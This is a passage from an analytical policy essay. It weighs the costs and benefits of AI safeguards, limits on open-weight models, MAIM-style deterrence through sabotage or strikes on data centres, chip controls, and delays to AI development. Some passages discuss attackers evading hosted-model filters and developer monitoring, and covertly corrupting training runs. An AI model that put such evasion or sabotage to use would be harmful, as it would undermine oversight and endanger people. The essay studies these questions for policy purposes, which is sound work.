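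Filters on hosted models are the hardest to judge, because an attacker who leaves a hosted model for an open one usually gets a weaker tool but also escapes the developer's monitoring. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for the software that runs web code in Chrome, CAISI scored the open model GLM-5.2 at 21.4%. With the developers' filters off, the hosted models Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview scored 38.1% and 57.2%. Suppose an open model is 60% as useful to attackers, and the hosted developer's monitoring would have stopped half of the attacks even without a filter. Then r is 1.2 (0.6 ÷ 0.5), and the filter would backfire if more than 83% of attackers switched. There are no good estimates of r or of the share of attackers who would switch.

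Open-weight models are probably catching up with closed models in hacking skill. AISI found that open-weight models released in 2026 matched closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months in most of 2025. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the score CAISI gave Mythos Preview. Anthropic also judged GLM-5.3's exploit-building abilities to be similarly strong, so at least one rival caught up sooner than Anthropic had predicted in June.

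Other results are less alarming. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites a joint US and UK test of Kimi K3, another leading Chinese model. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its choice, in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with safeguards off, did so in an average of 20.

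### Why publish, and why not

The case for restricting the most dangerous open-weight models is that publication is permanent. Anthropic can respond to a new jailbreak for Fable by changing the filter the same day, and it can close the accounts of people who abuse the model. Z.ai can do neither for copies of GLM-5.3 that have already been downloaded, even if someone discovers a new use for the model in attacks. AISI calls this a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". By contrast, a developer that waits can still publish later. Even a limit that attackers eventually get around could be useful if it gives software makers a few more months to fix flaws.

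AISI also describes what such limits would take away. People can run an open-weight model without sending sensitive data to its developer, and can adapt it to their own work. The developer can't withdraw it or change it without warning. Some safety research, including AISI's own, requires access to the weights. If hosted models refuse to help a hospital or laboratory during an emergency, an open model may be the only capable one available. Fasano and colleagues, who are very critical of GLM-5.3's safeguards, accept that its abilities can also help defenders.

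American developers who stopped publishing open-weight models would also lose influence over how others build and use them. Partly for this reason, the House committees want the United States to develop competitive open-weight models. Companies would then have a domestic alternative to Chinese models, and the developers could test for dangerous abilities before publication. But attackers could also download a stronger American model, and like a Chinese one, it could not be recalled once published.

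US chip controls may also have made the problem worse by encouraging Chinese developers to publish their models' weights, the form of release that is hardest to safeguard. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Chinese start-ups with too few chips struggle to serve their users while training their next model. Publishing the weights lets customers supply their own computing power. Webster also mentions other motives, such as attracting investors and staff, and nobody has measured how much the chip shortage contributed.

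### If every leading country restricted open weights

If the United States, the EU and China all restricted new releases, attackers would have far fewer alternatives. With r at 1.5, a fall in d from 80% to 30% would turn a 20% increase in harm into a 55% reduction. The objection about less careful developers would then be much weaker, at least until a developer in another country caught up.

Models already in circulation would remain available after a ban, and people could improve them. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by training GLM-5.2 further, and in Z.ai's tests the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. A well-funded group could do something similar with a published model, though few criminals have Z.ai's staff or computing power. Old models would also become less useful to attackers as defenders repaired the flaws those models can find.

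Governments could easily detect a breach of an international agreement to limit open-weight models, because the released weights would be public. But they couldn't undo the release, and any country whose developers kept publishing weights would attract the users that developers elsewhere had given up.

Defenders would lose more under a worldwide restriction than under an American one, so c would rise as d fell. Under a worldwide restriction, Hugging Face would have had no recent Chinese model to use. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) warns that a Chinese cut-off could hurt start-ups and research institutions around the world even more than it hurt the Chinese industry. Many of them chose open models because they could not afford American models or did not want to depend on them.

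China's position is unsettled. In July its officials talked with companies including Alibaba and Z.ai about curbing overseas access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The same month, President Xi Jinping called for both more "open source and openness" and AI that stays secure and controllable. Webster doubts that Beijing will stop open releases out of fear of domestic dissent, since it already monitors the Chinese internet closely, but he thinks it might if the threat of cyberattacks on China's own interests grows.

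## Could enforcing limits on AI raise the risk of nuclear war?

Governments could easily spot a country that broke a ban on publishing open-weight models, but a country could train a powerful model in secret. Some people who want to limit AI development therefore think governments should be ready to sabotage or bomb the data centres of a country that exceeds the limit. Critics fear that this could start a war between nuclear powers. This harm is only a prediction, because no such limit exists and there is no public record of a government attacking a data centre to stop AI development. The prediction is plausible if the target has nuclear weapons, but an uncontrolled race to build powerful AI could also lead to war, and nobody has a good estimate of either risk.

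### Three proposals

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (the founder of Scale AI) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. They argue that if only one country had superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, it might be able to disarm its rivals, or might lose control of the AI. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and expecting this should deter every country from trying.

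Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that countries will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. To make this less chaotic, they propose that governments discuss what would provoke them, start with mild sabotage and allow inspections. The original MAIM proposal also recommends building data centres far from cities.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in 2023 for a worldwide halt to large training runs. He wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement broke the halt, and that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such runs. He later explained that he meant the risk that the other country would retaliate, and that he opposed using nuclear weapons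 first. Yudkowsky believes that sufficiently powerful AI, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone, which would make a nuclear war with survivors the smaller danger. He also thinks countries should announce in advance what they would fight over, because a lack of clarity helped start both world wars.

MIRI has since drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. If there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes.

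Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. They think the threat of force is necessary because some governments may wrongly see superintelligence as a prize. They try to contain the danger by requiring that force be a last resort, proportionate and limited to stopping the project, and that the attacker state publicly what would make it end the attack. Members also promise not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action.

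### Detecting a violation

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power and give off so much heat, but an outsider can't easily tell what the chips inside are doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and US officials mistaking this for a rush towards superintelligence. Governments can also miss real progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior US officials in January 2025, partly because its developers had relied on better algorithms, which don't show up in satellite images.

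A government that fears missing a real threat will accept many false alarms. Suppose it thinks that letting a rival win would be ten times as bad as the consequences of a strike. It would then minimise its expected losses by striking whenever it put the chance of a real threat above 10%. If the evidence only just met this standard each time, about nine in ten strikes would hit a harmless project. The ratio is invented, but a government that feared superintelligence more would act on weaker evidence.

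Closer monitoring would help, but Arnold's AI Frontiers essay points out that the spying a country needs to follow a rival's progress could also let it steal the rival's methods and catch up.

The draft treaty would reduce the uncertainty through inspections, protection for whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. However, a surprise inspection needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could presumably block an inspection of its own sites. A member does not need the council's approval to take Protective Actions, which can include an attack, though it is supposed to try measures such as sanctions first except in an emergency. In a dispute between the two countries, the rules could therefore make it easier for one to attack the other than to inspect its sites.

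### Deciding when to attack

MAIM's clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human involvement. Developers already use AI in their research, so a rival would have to judge from outside how much of the work people still do. David Abecassis, who helped write the treaty, argues that a recursion could also produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years under most projections.

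They also say the trigger doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure, without saying exactly how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a country that shuts down another's power grid knows what it has done, while a developer that gradually hands over its research to AI might cross a vague line without noticing.

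The treaty's limit is much clearer, but crossing it would not always be dangerous. If each H100 chip performs 500 trillion useful calculations a second, a hidden cluster of 10,000 could reach the limit of 10²⁴ calculations in a little over two days, less than the five days the treaty gives an accused country to explain itself. Yet DeepSeek used about four times the limit to train R1, which is not a superintelligence. A single breach would usually leave time to talk, and would be a poor reason to bomb a country.

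### From sabotage to a nuclear alert

An attacker then has to find the right targets. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are more vulnerable than Mazarr suggests, because the largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links.

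Both could be right, because an attacker might destroy the largest sites and miss the smaller ones. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is equal to 290,000 H100s, enough for about 18,000 clusters at the treaty's limit of 16 H100s each. One such cluster would need years to complete a banned training run, but a government could combine many of them.

Supporters of MAIM hope that most sabotage would be covert and mild, such as corrupting a training run. But the victim may not know who did it, and could blame the wrong country. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, since the fear of sabotage is enough to deter. That may be true, but it would not prevent a victim from retaliating against the wrong country.

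Covert sabotage may also stop working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. The treaty's promise not to retaliate would be little help in such a crisis, because it binds only members and the country under attack might never have joined.

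A government might still order a strike because it expected the fighting to stay limited. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a rival could judge a conventional attack or cyberattack on American data centres less dangerous than letting the United States win the AI race. Such options could make an attack more likely because they seem less likely to provoke full retaliation. The paper also cites a war game about such a race in which the countries that were behind regularly went to war. A game shows how its players reason, but not how often real governments would act that way.

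The most dangerous moment would probably come when the victim had to guess the attack's purpose. Some data centres serve armed forces and intelligence agencies, and Scher and colleagues accept that these may exceed the treaty's chip limit for reasons unrelated to AI. If an attack disabled military computers or communications, the victim might think it was the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces. It could then put those forces on alert to help them survive, and the attacker might do the same. Building data centres far from cities would save civilian lives, but would not prevent this misunderstanding unless governments also kept AI work separate from military systems.

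### RAND's critique and the reply

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, wrote one of the main critiques of MAIM. They doubt that the threat of attack would stop a determined country. If the only penalty for racing is that a rival destroys the AI project, giving up voluntarily leaves a country about as badly off as being attacked, so it might as well continue and hope to finish first.

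They also fear that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Even if the threat isn't credible, as they claim, it could still lead to war, because a country could ignore it as a bluff and discover too late that its rival meant it.

Mazarr argues in his own essay that MAIM also reverses the logic of MAD. During the Cold War, each superpower could survive a first strike and still destroy the other, so neither could gain by attacking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be ready to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is about pre-emption, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think it only needs to work for some years, until countries can agree on a system they can verify.

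Much of the disagreement depends on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, with progress much faster in some fields than in others, so there would be no single moment when a country had to attack or accept defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could suddenly turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Governments might act on the fear of this happening even if it were mistaken, although Mazarr sees little sign that American or Chinese leaders think this way yet.

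The two sides also disagree about protecting data centres. Mazarr would protect and disperse them so that an attack would achieve less, and would have both countries promise not to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. MAIM's supporters worry that a rival would see heavy protection as preparation for a bid to dominate.

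Hendrycks and Khoja's main reply is that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself, since poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments even without a deterrence policy. *The Manhattan Trap* supports this point by describing how a race could provoke a pre-emptive attack even if there were no treaty to enforce. The relevant comparison is therefore between the risk of war with and without enforcement.

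Suppose that an uncontrolled race has a 4% chance of causing a nuclear war, and that an enforced limit lowers this to 2% if it holds but raises it to 10% if it breaks down. The limit then reduces the risk only if its chance of breaking down is below 25%. These numbers are invented, but they help show where people disagree. RAND's critics think a breakdown is likely, while Hendrycks and Khoja think the race is very dangerous. The calculation leaves out any AI catastrophe that the limit prevents, and preventing one is Yudkowsky's main reason for wanting a limit.

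Some of MAIM's recommendations, such as talks and inspections, would probably make war less likely even if nobody threatened to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that rivals would accept inspections without that threat. If they are wrong, governments could get most of the benefit without the threat, which is the most dangerous part of the policy.

Shut-off switches could also replace some of the threats. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either country could respond to the other's withdrawal from the treaty without bombing. They left this proposal out of the draft. The switches would bring back the danger of a stolen key, and a country that lost its computing power in a crisis might still treat the shutdown as an attack.

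### Osirak and Stuxnet

Scher and colleagues point to earlier efforts to stop nuclear programmes as precedents for their treaty, and Yudkowsky has cited Israel's strike on Osirak, an Iraqi reactor. The outcomes were mixed:

| Case | Action | What the target did next | Did the target have nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Israel bombed a reactor | Began a secret weapons programme | No |
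| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Malware wrecked Iranian centrifuges | Replaced them | No |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | Fired missiles at Israel and a US base | No |
| North Korea, 2006 | The United Nations imposed sanctions after a nuclear test | Kept its weapons | Yes |

Yudkowsky argues that without Israel's strike on Osirak, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, found in 2011 that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the attack and started one in response. The strike forced Iraq to take a slower, harder route, enriching uranium in secret. Ten years later, the country was still close to being able to build a bomb. The strike may therefore have delayed one path to a weapon while making Iraq more determined to get one.

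A strike on a data centre could have a similar effect. The survivors would have good reason to hide their remaining chips and spread them over many sites. Hiding would also get easier with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a secret project would need only about one twenty-seventh as many chips after three years. The treaty would restrict research on algorithms partly to prevent this.

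Stuxnet is better evidence that sabotage can happen without leading to open war. The United States and Israel reportedly created this malware, which changed the speed of Iran's centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. It destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those at Iran's main enrichment plant. Iran did not respond with military force, but it replaced the machines and continued enriching uranium. The malware also spread to many computers outside the plant, which is how security researchers found it.

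Sabotaging an AI model in this way could create a danger that sabotaging centrifuges doesn't. A developer that failed to notice the corrupted training might deploy a faulty model, perhaps in a military system. This risk is speculative, but it is a reason to prefer sabotage that stops a training run outright.

None of the countries that suffered sabotage or bombing in these cases could answer with nuclear weapons, so the cases provide little evidence about what would happen if China, Russia or the United States were attacked. Scher and colleagues concede that penalties were not enough to stop North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. A country might conclude from these cases that getting nuclear weapons is the best way to protect its data centres.

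### Chip controls and Taiwan

A war over Taiwan could bring the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, into direct conflict. China claims the island and has not ruled out using force to take it. American controls on chip sales could affect China's decision to go to war, because so many advanced chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

The controls might make war more likely by reducing what China would lose from it. If Chinese companies can't buy the best chips from Taiwan, a war that destroyed TSMC's factories would hurt American AI developers far more than Chinese ones. The fear of falling behind could also give Beijing a reason to attack sooner. *The Manhattan Trap* lists chip factories among the likely targets of a country trying to stop an American superintelligence project. Taiwan is therefore an attractive target under MAIM, because China could do great damage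 to American AI by blockading the island, without attacking American soil.

Other effects of the controls make war less attractive. American restrictions on chipmaking machines have held back China's factories, so its industry still needs many of the ordinary chips that Taiwan can legally sell. China could not easily secure those chips by capturing TSMC, because TSMC's factories depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers. If the controls also slow the growth of China's military power, its leaders may be less confident of winning.

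The balance could change as China becomes more self-sufficient. Washington may also have less reason to defend Taiwan as TSMC builds more factories in the United States. But China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the chip controls, and Beijing's view of its military chances and of Taiwanese politics probably matters much more than the controls do. Nobody has measured how the controls alone affect the risk of war, and it isn't clear whether they raise or lower it.

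### Safety language and military AI

Some critics think concern about AI safety can increase military danger even without a treaty or airstrike. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety organisations use the supposed arms race with China and speculative talk of extinction to justify rapid military use of AI. They say armed forces may therefore accept systems that would fail the usual safety standards for critical equipment. They call this "safety revisionism" and complain that the AI industry uses engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" in much weaker senses.

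They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped build the first atomic bombs and later developed methods for judging the safety of nuclear power. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, a level similar to everyday risks. He thought experts should measure the risks and democratic institutions should decide how much risk to accept. Governments have not agreed on a comparable limit for AI.

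The charge about language has some support. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic presents safety as central to its work, has argued for using advanced AI to achieve "robust military superiority". *The Manhattan Trap* quotes this as the kind of statement that gives China and Russia reason to fear an American project. But the charge does not fit everyone who worries about extinction. Scher and colleagues want both superpowers to stop racing, which is the opposite of what Khlaaf and Myers West object to.

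It is much harder to show that safety language has changed what armed forces do. They have their own reasons to want AI, including fear of how rivals will use it, and might have adopted it just as quickly if nobody had warned that AI could cause human extinction.

The possible connection to nuclear war is still serious because an unreliable system that helps officers interpret warnings could report an attack that isn't happening or make a weak signal look certain. For military decision support and systems close to nuclear weapons, the Federation of American Scientists recommends independent review, records that investigators can check, tests of how people use the system, and stricter approval for riskier uses.

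## Does slowing AI prolong exposure to other catastrophes?

A pause in AI development could do harm even if every country kept to it without being forced, because people would wait longer for any protection that more advanced AI could give against pandemics, nuclear war or cyberattacks. On one plausible set of guesses, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point to the chance of another catastrophe, and the training delay Anthropic announced in November 2026 adds almost nothing. Both the harm and the benefit are predictions.

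### Risks of waiting and risks of moving

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. For example, the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect asteroids, the more likely a large one is to hit. A step risk, which others call a transition risk, comes from moving to a new condition, and its size depends on how well people prepare for the move.

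When the move would also end the state risk, delay makes the move safer by allowing more time to prepare, but it leaves people in the dangerous state for longer. In 2014 Bostrom thought the state risks were low compared with the step risk from AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on his book, this was a big reason he considered fast progress in computer hardware undesirable.

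Bostrom's recent work puts more weight on the harm of waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient could wait for a better surgeon, but might die of the disease first.

### What a ten-year delay would cost

If a catastrophe has the same chance h of happening each year, the chance of at least one in T years is:

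1 − (1 − h)^T

If the yearly risk of another catastrophe is 0.1%, the chance of one during a ten-year delay is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. The delay therefore reduces the overall risk only if it cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than about one percentage point. If that chance is 10% today and ten years of safety work lower it to 8%, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes rises from 90% to about 91.1%. If the work lowers it only to 9.5%, the chance of avoiding both falls to 89.6%.

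The figure of 0.1% a year is close to what the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates imply. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe, which would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, at about one in six over the next century. He put the chance of one from AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in 30 and from nuclear war at about one in 1,000. The risks other than AI total roughly 8% a century, or a little under 0.1% a year. These are one person's judgements, and Ord warned that the true values could easily be three times higher or lower.

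The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Advanced AI would remove the other risk completely and immediately.
- The yearly risk stays the same during the delay, and the delay itself does not change it, for instance by causing a war.
- Both catastrophes are equally bad, and nothing else about the delay matters, including the diseases AI might have cured.
- AI that arrives ten years late is just as useful as it would have been earlier.

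The result depends most on the first assumption, which is also the hardest to believe. An AI system could design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, make it and persuade others to take it. It could advise governments on disarmament, but they might not disarm. If AI removed only half of the risk from other catastrophes, the added risk from waiting would also halve.

| If the yearly risk from other catastrophes is 0.1% and... | Change in that risk from a ten-year delay |
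|---|---|
| AI would remove all of it | +1.0 percentage point |
| AI would remove half of it | +0.5 points |
| Defences improve without stronger AI, cutting it by 10% a year | +0.65 points |
| AI that people already have raises it to 0.3%, and stronger AI would remove all of it | +3.0 points |
| Stronger AI would double it | −1.0 point |

In the last case, the delay is worthwhile even if nobody makes AI any safer, because it postpones a new source of danger. That case is plausible. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Amodei (2026) worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

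### When the delay happens

AI could also make the world more dangerous first and safer later, if it helps attackers before it can protect everyone. Suppose the dangerous period lasts three years and the yearly risk of catastrophe rises to 0.5% during it, for a total risk of about 1.5%. Slowing AI so that the period lasts six years would double the total to about 3%.

Pausing for ten years beforehand gives people time to prepare for the middle period, though they must still go through it. If they use the time to improve vaccines and repair software well enough to keep the yearly risk at 0.1% throughout, the total risk over all 13 years is about 1.3%. The pause would then reduce the danger from pandemics and cyberattacks as well as from AI.

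Bostrom also discusses the middle period, when specialised AI could spread the ability to make new bioweapons and political tension could start a major war. If death rates change suddenly around that time, he expects them to rise, since new medicines take years to reach most people. This is one of his reasons for keeping any pause short once advanced AI is available. A breakthrough against ageing would be a reason to wait longer, because people could then wait decades for safer AI and still expect to be alive.

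### How safe is safe enough?

A simple rule for when to launch comes from *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forum post that considers only whether humanity survives. Let p be the chance that launching superintelligence now would cause a catastrophe, and r the share of that risk that another year of safety work would remove. Waiting a year then gains r × p. It costs h × (1 − p), the chance that some other catastrophe destroys a world in which AI would have gone well. The best time to launch is when the gain equals the cost:

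p = h ÷ (h + r)

The post assumes that other catastrophes pose a 0.1% risk each year and that each year of delay cuts the risk from AI by a tenth, which makes the acceptable risk from AI about 1%. If that risk were 10% today, getting it down to 1% would take about 22 years. Over that time, other catastrophes would add about two percentage points of risk, while the risk from AI would fall by nine.

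A government that cares mainly about its own survival would launch much sooner. If it put its own yearly risk from nuclear attack at 1%, then by the same formula it would launch once the AI risk fell to about 9%.

The post points out that publishing a safety technique can increase the danger. Suppose a new technique cuts the AI risk from 12% to 8%. A government that would have waited at 12% now launches, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%. Someone with a fuel-efficient car may drive further for a similar reason, but here the extra risk falls on everyone.

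### Why the published answers differ

Much of the disagreement is about whose interests count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live. Delaying the settlement of space would waste enormous numbers of possible lives, but extinction would lose all of them, so he calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. That figure leaves out the risk that accumulates during the delay. At 0.1% a year, extinction would be practically certain long before ten million years had passed.

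The 2026 paper counts only people who are alive now. Suppose they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, but would have 1,400 if it succeeds and keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97% (1 − 40 ÷ 1,400). If success gave them only 20 extra years, the cut-off would be 33%.

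Those figures compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets safety improve over time, the best delay is usually between zero and nine years. A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very fast and nearly pointless if it improves very slowly. He expects safety to improve fastest just after the first fully capable system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. He therefore often favours building that system quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely.

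In this paper, the main danger of waiting is death from ordinary causes. Bostrom sets that risk at a constant 2.5% a year, 25 times the 0.1% used above. Over ten years the risk is 22%, so a delay that long would need to make AI far safer to be worthwhile.

Bostrom's model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. He notes that 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, about 0.75% of the world's population. His model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today are young enough to survive the next decade. The share who would die during a ten-year delay is closer to 8% than to the 22% his model implies, and correcting for this would make his recommended delays longer.

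According to a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom had planned to analyse extinction risk as well but set it aside, and other factors matter for an overall judgement. Treating the 97% figure as his policy advice goes too far. In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still objects strongly to the paper, calling it an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

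Economists have reached a conclusion similar to Bostrom's through different reasoning. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020, in work he later developed with Philip Trammell, that humanity may be in a "time of perils", already able to build weapons that could end civilisation but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. In Bostrom's summary, faster growth can improve long-run survival by shortening this period, even if it raises the risk in the near term. For example, if the risk were a constant 0.1% a year, the total would be 9.5% over a century and 4.9% over 50 years.

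The argument that slowing AI prolongs exposure to other catastrophes works for state risks, which depend on how long a period lasts, but not for a step risk, the risk of making a transition, that grows when people hurry. Ord's estimates suggest that this is a serious gap in the argument, since he rates the risk from AI higher than the risk from all other dangers combined. If he is right, and if extra time makes AI much safer, a moderate delay is worth the added exposure to other dangers. Someone who thinks safety research achieves little until the final system exists would prefer the delay to come later.

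### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

Anthropic announced two separate delays on 30 November, which some news reports treated as one. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

The training delay and the release pause had different reasons. Amodei wanted to use the training delay to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he told the public no incident had prompted the decision. The release pause was a response to a known weakness in the classifiers against misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying they were "not yet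 at the standard" that more capable models require.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, modelled the six-week training delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is much shorter than six weeks largely because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

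Three days of extra exposure at a risk of 0.1% a year adds about 0.0008 percentage points of risk, or one chance in 120,000. The delay would offset that if it cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.999%. Even if the whole six weeks counted as extra exposure, the added risk would be about 0.01 percentage points.

Bostrom's way of counting makes a three-day delay look much more harmful. About 510,000 people die in that time, and a superintelligence that ended ageing and disease might have saved most of them. But they are about 0.006% of the world's population, so lowering the AI risk from 10% to 9.99% would still more than make up for the delay.

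Even that benefit depends on what Anthropic does with the time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Better security could keep reducing risk long after January, since anyone who stole the model's weights could run it without Anthropic's filters. But Anthropic might have done much of this work without the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) also wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay would have little effect, good or bad.

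A delay could do more harm by letting a less careful developer get ahead. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival uses the time to take the lead and skimps on safety, the chance of an AI catastrophe could rise by far more than 0.0008 points. If rivals copy the delay, as Amodei hopes, the benefit could also be larger.

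The release pause probably matters more to defenders in the short term because it withholds a better tool for finding and repairing flaws. Defenders can still use Fable 5.2, so they lose only the improvement, which attackers lose too. Anthropic gave no end date, and nobody has estimated the effect on either group.

### Longer delays

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk from AI. A year's delay would add about 0.1 percentage points of other risk, so on his view the delay would be well worth the added risk.

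His concrete proposals would gain less time than that. He suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, developers would keep using their previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

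The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, and a delay that long gives other dangers time to matter. The group's forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless development is deliberately slowed (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably needs an international agreement.

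If the plan delays superintelligence by 13 years, other catastrophes would add about 1.3 percentage points of risk at 0.1% a year, or 3.8 points if AI already in use had raised the yearly risk to 0.3%. Someone who thinks the plan would cut the risk from AI from 20% to 5% should accept either increase. Someone who thinks it would cut that risk from 5% to 1% would find the plan worthwhile at the lower yearly risk, but at the higher one the benefit and the added risk would roughly cancel out. That person would reject the plan in both cases if they also counted the roughly one in ten people now alive who would die during the wait, and believed superintelligence would have saved them.

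## How can one risk be weighed against another?

The estimates of the harm from delaying AI depended on guesses about two risks. A developer deciding how strict to make a filter needs more than guesses, and analysts have developed several methods for comparing risks. Graham and Wiener's risk tradeoff analysis is the most complete, because it covers the harm a safeguard does as well as the harm it prevents. But no method can yet show whether a particular AI safeguard does more good than harm, mainly because hardly anyone has measured what defenders lose because of safeguards.

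A useful method has to count countervailing risks, cope with probabilities that nobody knows well, show who bears the harm and give an answer that people can act on. None of the main methods does all of this:

| Method | Counts countervailing risks? | Copes with poorly known probabilities? | Shows who bears the harm? | Gives a usable answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tradeoff analysis | Yes, and side benefits too | Partly | Yes | Only if someone can estimate both risks |
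| Marginal-risk analysis | No | Partly, by stating assumptions | Not usually | Yes, on whether a model adds danger |
| Differential technology development | Partly | Fairly well | No | Yes, on what should come first, but not on how long to wait |
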